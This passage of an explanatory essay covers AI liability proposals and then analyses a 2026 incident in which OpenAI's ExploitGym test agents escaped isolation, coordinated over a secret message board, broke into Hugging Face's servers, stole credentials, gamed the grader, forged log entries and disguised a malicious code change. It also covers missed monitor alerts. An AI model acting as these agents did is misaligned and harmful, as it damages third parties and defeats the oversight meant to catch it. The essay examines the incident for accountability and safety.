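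A fuller discussion draft followed in December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It is not law, and Maloy is its only Republican backer. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Another proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

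Under the SAFE AI Act's approach, a developer that said "we never meant it to do that" would be supporting the case for its liability rather than excusing itself. But the word "unintended" raises the question of whose intention counts, since a poisoner who uses a chatbot wants the harm and the chatbot's developer presumably does not. If the developer's intention is the standard, the rule could cover a good deal of misuse as well as misalignment. If the user's intention counts too, lawyers would have to argue about whether a harm came from misuse or misalignment, which other liability rules let them avoid.

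### What still depends on intention

Under AB 316 or the EU directive, a court can order a company to pay without deciding whether the event was misuse or misalignment. The amount may still depend on what people knew and wanted. In copyright law, an example Ayres and Balkin give, someone who copies a work unlawfully is liable even without meaning to infringe, but wilful infringement can raise the damages to as much as $150,000 per work. In California, courts can award extra damages to punish defendants who acted with malice, which can include a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The managers who foresaw the shortage might have to pay these extra damages, while managers who had overlooked the villages through ordinary carelessness would not.

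Intention can determine whether the defendant or an insurer pays the damages. California law bars insurers from covering losses that a policyholder causes wilfully, but allows them to cover negligence. A developer with good insurance therefore has a financial reason to argue that it caused harm through carelessness, not on purpose.

Courts can also order people to change what they do, but to do so they need to know what went wrong. Banning the poisoner from using the chatbot might protect other relatives. In the learned-goal case, no such ban would help, and a judge might have to order the firm to stop using the system until its engineers found out which deliveries it was neglecting.

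## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident read in three ways

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had assigned them hacking exercises, and no human told them to attack another company. People have described the incident as misalignment, as a system doing what its makers asked, and as corporate misconduct.

### Agents with impossible tasks

The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a piece of software with a known weakness. The agent must use that weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it succeeded. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran them without some of the safeguards that protect its public products. It placed them in computer environments that it meant to isolate from one another and from the internet.

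Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, because the specified weakness gave no way of reaching the flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and the agents rarely gave up.

OpenAI invited researchers from METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to leave one another messages. Between 8 and 13 July they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, mostly about how to cheat. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face to look for material about the test. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

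According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, and copied some internal data and four private code repositories. They altered another private repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products. They also broke into an application belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI's customer data was unaffected.

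*The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Hugging Face said in July that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models. The company had already reported the attack to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible.

### Nine weeks of warnings

Nguyen and colleagues used the published accounts to work out when OpenAI received warnings and what it decided to do.

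| Date in 2026 | Nguyen and colleagues' sequence | OpenAI's own account |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. OpenAI shuts nothing down. | Confirms what the team saw |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace it to agents using a message board and advise that the test need not stop. | Confirms this and attributes the advice to on-call staff |
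| 5–7 July | A second alert reveals that agents have taken control of an internal service. OpenAI makes partial repairs and resumes the tests on 7 July. | Confirms this, and adds that leaders handling the response did not know about the message board |
| 10–13 July | About 700 agents take part in the intrusion. | Dates the break-in to Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July |
| 19–29 July | After a third alert, OpenAI confirms its models' involvement on 20 July. It shuts down the research models on 23 July, stops training on 25 July and finds a last copy running on 29 July. | Confirms the dates, and adds that it began stopping the ExploitGym tests on 19 July |

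OpenAI's account supports the sequence on every important decision, including resuming the tests four days before the break-in, but some details need correcting. Nguyen and colleagues say the experiments ended roughly nine weeks after the first warning, but they count until OpenAI found the last copy of the model. The tests that led to the attack stopped about eight weeks after the first warning.

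They also mention the 1,200 agents and 70,000 messages in their entry for 27 June, but METR counted those messages after the tests had resumed in July. The on-call staff who let the test continue in June had evidence of a message board, but the published records don't show how large it was then.

### Misaligned, obedient or badly supervised

The United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes the first reading in its September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The panel presents the incident as a warning about "capable agents pursuing goals that conflict with human intentions", and says greater capability can help misaligned systems find loopholes and hide what they do. It doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is, but notes that stopping these agents doesn't prove people could stop more capable ones.

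OpenAI came to a similar view gradually. It announced the incident on 21 July under the heading "Security" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on a narrow testing goal (OpenAI, 2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident", as Common Dreams reported. By late August the company was calling the agents' actions misaligned. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI first saw a security problem because the agents had compromised a whole platform, and later concluded that they had used "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

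Critics suspect that talk of misalignment helps companies avoid blame. OpenAI's change of wording is weak evidence for this, because in its August account the company also admits that it missed early signals and left some of its best safeguards switched off. OpenAI originally described the incident as a security failure, which is closer to the description Nguyen and colleagues prefer, a conventional failure of safeguards.

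Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, offered the second reading to Stokel-Walker the day after OpenAI's announcement. He denied that the system had gone rogue: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, replied that an instruction to solve a task had turned into something clearly unintended, and that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to solve it.

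The evidence published in August favours Hobbhahn's reading. According to METR, the instructions made clear that an agent should use only the specified weakness and would fail if it used another approach. The agents therefore did not follow the instructions as written.

The score didn't require the break-in either. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without completing the tasks. They then read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the grader would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. The break-in was an attempt to satisfy the grader described in the paper, and it didn't improve their scores.

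Woodward's remark better describes the agents' motive, since they were trying to pass the test they had been given. He also said that letting the agent get so far was "probably slightly reckless in some ways", so he was not using the remark to excuse OpenAI.

The third reading is that OpenAI was at fault. Tucker and colleagues call the incident corporate misbehaviour. The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar case in *Did OpenAI's New Model "Go Rogue"?* (2026), arguing that these systems are designed to get round restrictions and hack servers, so the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness. The ExploitGym paper had already reported that agents often used a weakness other than the one provided.

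But Newport also says that plans made by language models are often "misaligned with our intentions", so he thinks people must supervise them. His argument supports the first reading as well as the third.

### Was the break-in a means or a side effect?

The agents broke in because they thought it would help them pass their tests. OpenAI first said the agents wanted to steal test solutions, but METR found that they were mainly looking for clues about how the grader worked, since many were already confident that their tasks had no legitimate solution.

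The agents' behaviour also fits Bratman's marks of intention. Hundreds of them dropped other projects to work out how to get further into Hugging Face's systems. They divided up the work and asked one another to pause when their actions might conflict. When one approach failed, they looked for others.

Nobody has applied Ward and colleagues' test to such agents by giving them full information about the grader and checking whether they still attack, but one episode suggests what might happen. An agent that had organised much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the software it was supposed to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. METR warns that the record ends soon afterwards, so the agent may have run out of time.

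Other harms were side effects of a deliberate intrusion. The agents gained nothing from the work they caused Hugging Face's staff or from the risk to its users. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

For OpenAI, the whole intrusion was a side effect. The company wanted to measure hacking skills, which did not require anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems. No published evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the attack, so it wasn't misuse by the company. A well-meaning instructor could have started the same test with the same result.

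Some agents had also moved far from their original goal. OpenAI found that they began collecting access, credentials and information because these might be useful to the group. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest. Omohundro predicted that advanced systems would seek resources that help with many goals, and the agents' collecting is a real, small-scale example. But these agents had been trained to work together and shared a message board, so their behaviour doesn't show that a single system with an ordinary task would do the same.

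### Did the agents recognise that it was unwanted?

The records that METR examined indicate that many of the agents thought of their work as cheating, although early reports suggested that they might not have. METR concludes that agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they tended to help their peers.

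OpenAI quotes an agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" and potentially risky, then added "Yet goal solution". Another agent wrote that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm" and paused. When a different agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the paused agent treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

Other agents refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and that it would not take part. Some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. These cases are useful evidence because the agents' actions matched what they wrote.

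METR counted 533 agents as active on the board when the attack began, and more than 90% of them joined the attack. That rate may not hold for all such agents, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, and these 533 had already spent at least four hours on a message board devoted largely to cheating.

The agents also tried to hide evidence. At least 20% of those whose records METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with them, and about 7% of the records contained fake entries, all apparently small experiments. The agents wanted to fool the automated grader, not human investigators. This shows that they expected the grader to reject their methods, but it is weak evidence of whether they knew Hugging Face would object. One agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. This disguise is better evidence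 because, like Gemini's secrecy about the experiment it disabled, it suggests that the agent expected an objection.

Tucker and colleagues object to drawing such conclusions from the agents' writing, which they say reflects only what is plausible given the training data and context. Edited replays like Anthropic's could test this objection, but METR had no access to the main model in this case.

METR also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the records. The model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and METR could not rule out that it had lied. METR worries that this made its picture of the agents too charitable. If so, the report is more likely to understate their awareness than to exaggerate it.

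### What can such agents answer for?

The agents that recognised the problem and carried on had the relevant information, unlike the courier who doesn't know what is in the parcel. The refusals show that the same kind of system could decline. The agent that waited for "GO" looks more like the soldier, except that its order came from another agent with no authority over it, and a human hacker could hardly defend himself by citing a fellow hacker's permission.

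Blaming the agents still makes little sense, partly because OpenAI had so much influence over their behaviour. The company had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate. OpenAI later reviewed that training and found that the model had earned rewards for probing its surroundings in forbidden ways. This probing increased as training went on, as did serious cases of unauthorised communication.

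After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would try to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and control software that OpenAI uses in its public products. OpenAI had chosen to run the July tests without them. Since OpenAI can change its system's behavior this much, it can't plausibly pass responsibility to the system.

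OpenAI also encrypted the main model and restricted access to it, which contains the model but doesn't punish it.

### Was the harm foreseeable?

OpenAI had reason to expect something like this. By 7 July, staff had seen agents reach the internet without permission, communicate secretly and take control of an internal service. On 13 May, an agent in training had also used somebody's publicly exposed Hugging Face credential to search for a missing file, and on 26 May other agents had used such credentials to create a repository there. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July attack, and its report doesn't make clear whether anyone noticed that activity at the time.

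People inside the company may have expected trouble as well. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous employee as saying that "related incidents have been happening for a while". According to Newport, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had been warned of a possible "breakaway hacking incident" while it was using aggressive training methods to compete with Anthropic.

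In OpenAI's favour, the agents used previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI also made repairs before resuming the tests, which suggests it had some concern about the danger. However, the general kind of harm was foreseeable, because the agents had already escaped their restrictions more than once. Joshua Saxe, who has worked on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Stokel-Walker that such testing was "totally normal", but also thought OpenAI should have cut the test environment off from the outside world.

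The missing monitoring looks especially bad under Learned Hand's formula. OpenAI already had automated monitors that read agents' reasoning text. It used them on many other projects but not on these tests. It now says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The July version might have done worse, because OpenAI has improved its monitoring since then. Even so, extending the monitors to these tests would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm it could have prevented.

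The public evidence therefore makes a strong case for negligence. Recklessness is harder to establish, because it depends on what the people who restarted the tests knew. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to the message board. Yet OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July response didn't know the board existed. If that is true, the company had the warning but failed to pass it on to them. If they did know, their decision would look more like the managers' decision in the foreseen shortage, although OpenAI's leaders had no test result showing that a particular victim would be harmed.

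Prosecutors in a hacking case would also have to prove intent. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, cybersecurity expert Marcus Hutchins says that OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face.

### Missing records and open inquiries

The public still doesn't know who decided to resume the tests or what they had read beforehand. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it handled the early warnings. Its August blog post says that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, whereas its technical report from the same month says only that they "could have".

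METR's investigation does not fill the gap. OpenAI limited it to events between 26 June and 13 July, and almost all the records METR saw date from 7 July or later. It did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how the behaviour originated in training. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the report, though METR says this took out nothing important to its conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. It acknowledges that it did not want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators and that this affected some of its editorial judgements, but it stands by its conclusions.

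Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents the next day, so it is unclear how much further the attack would have gone if the organisers had kept running.

OpenAI didn't have to tell the public even this much. Booth reports that California and New York require large AI companies to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

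Official inquiries may be able to obtain internal messages and question staff. In November 2026, Nguyen and colleagues listed inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and a coalition of state attorneys general, among others. The attorneys general of California, Alabama, Montana and Florida have also taken up the matter separately. Nguyen and colleagues add that OpenAI fired three researchers who had raised alarms about its internal processes. Those researchers may be able to tell investigators whether the people who restarted the tests on 7 July had heard the earlier warnings.
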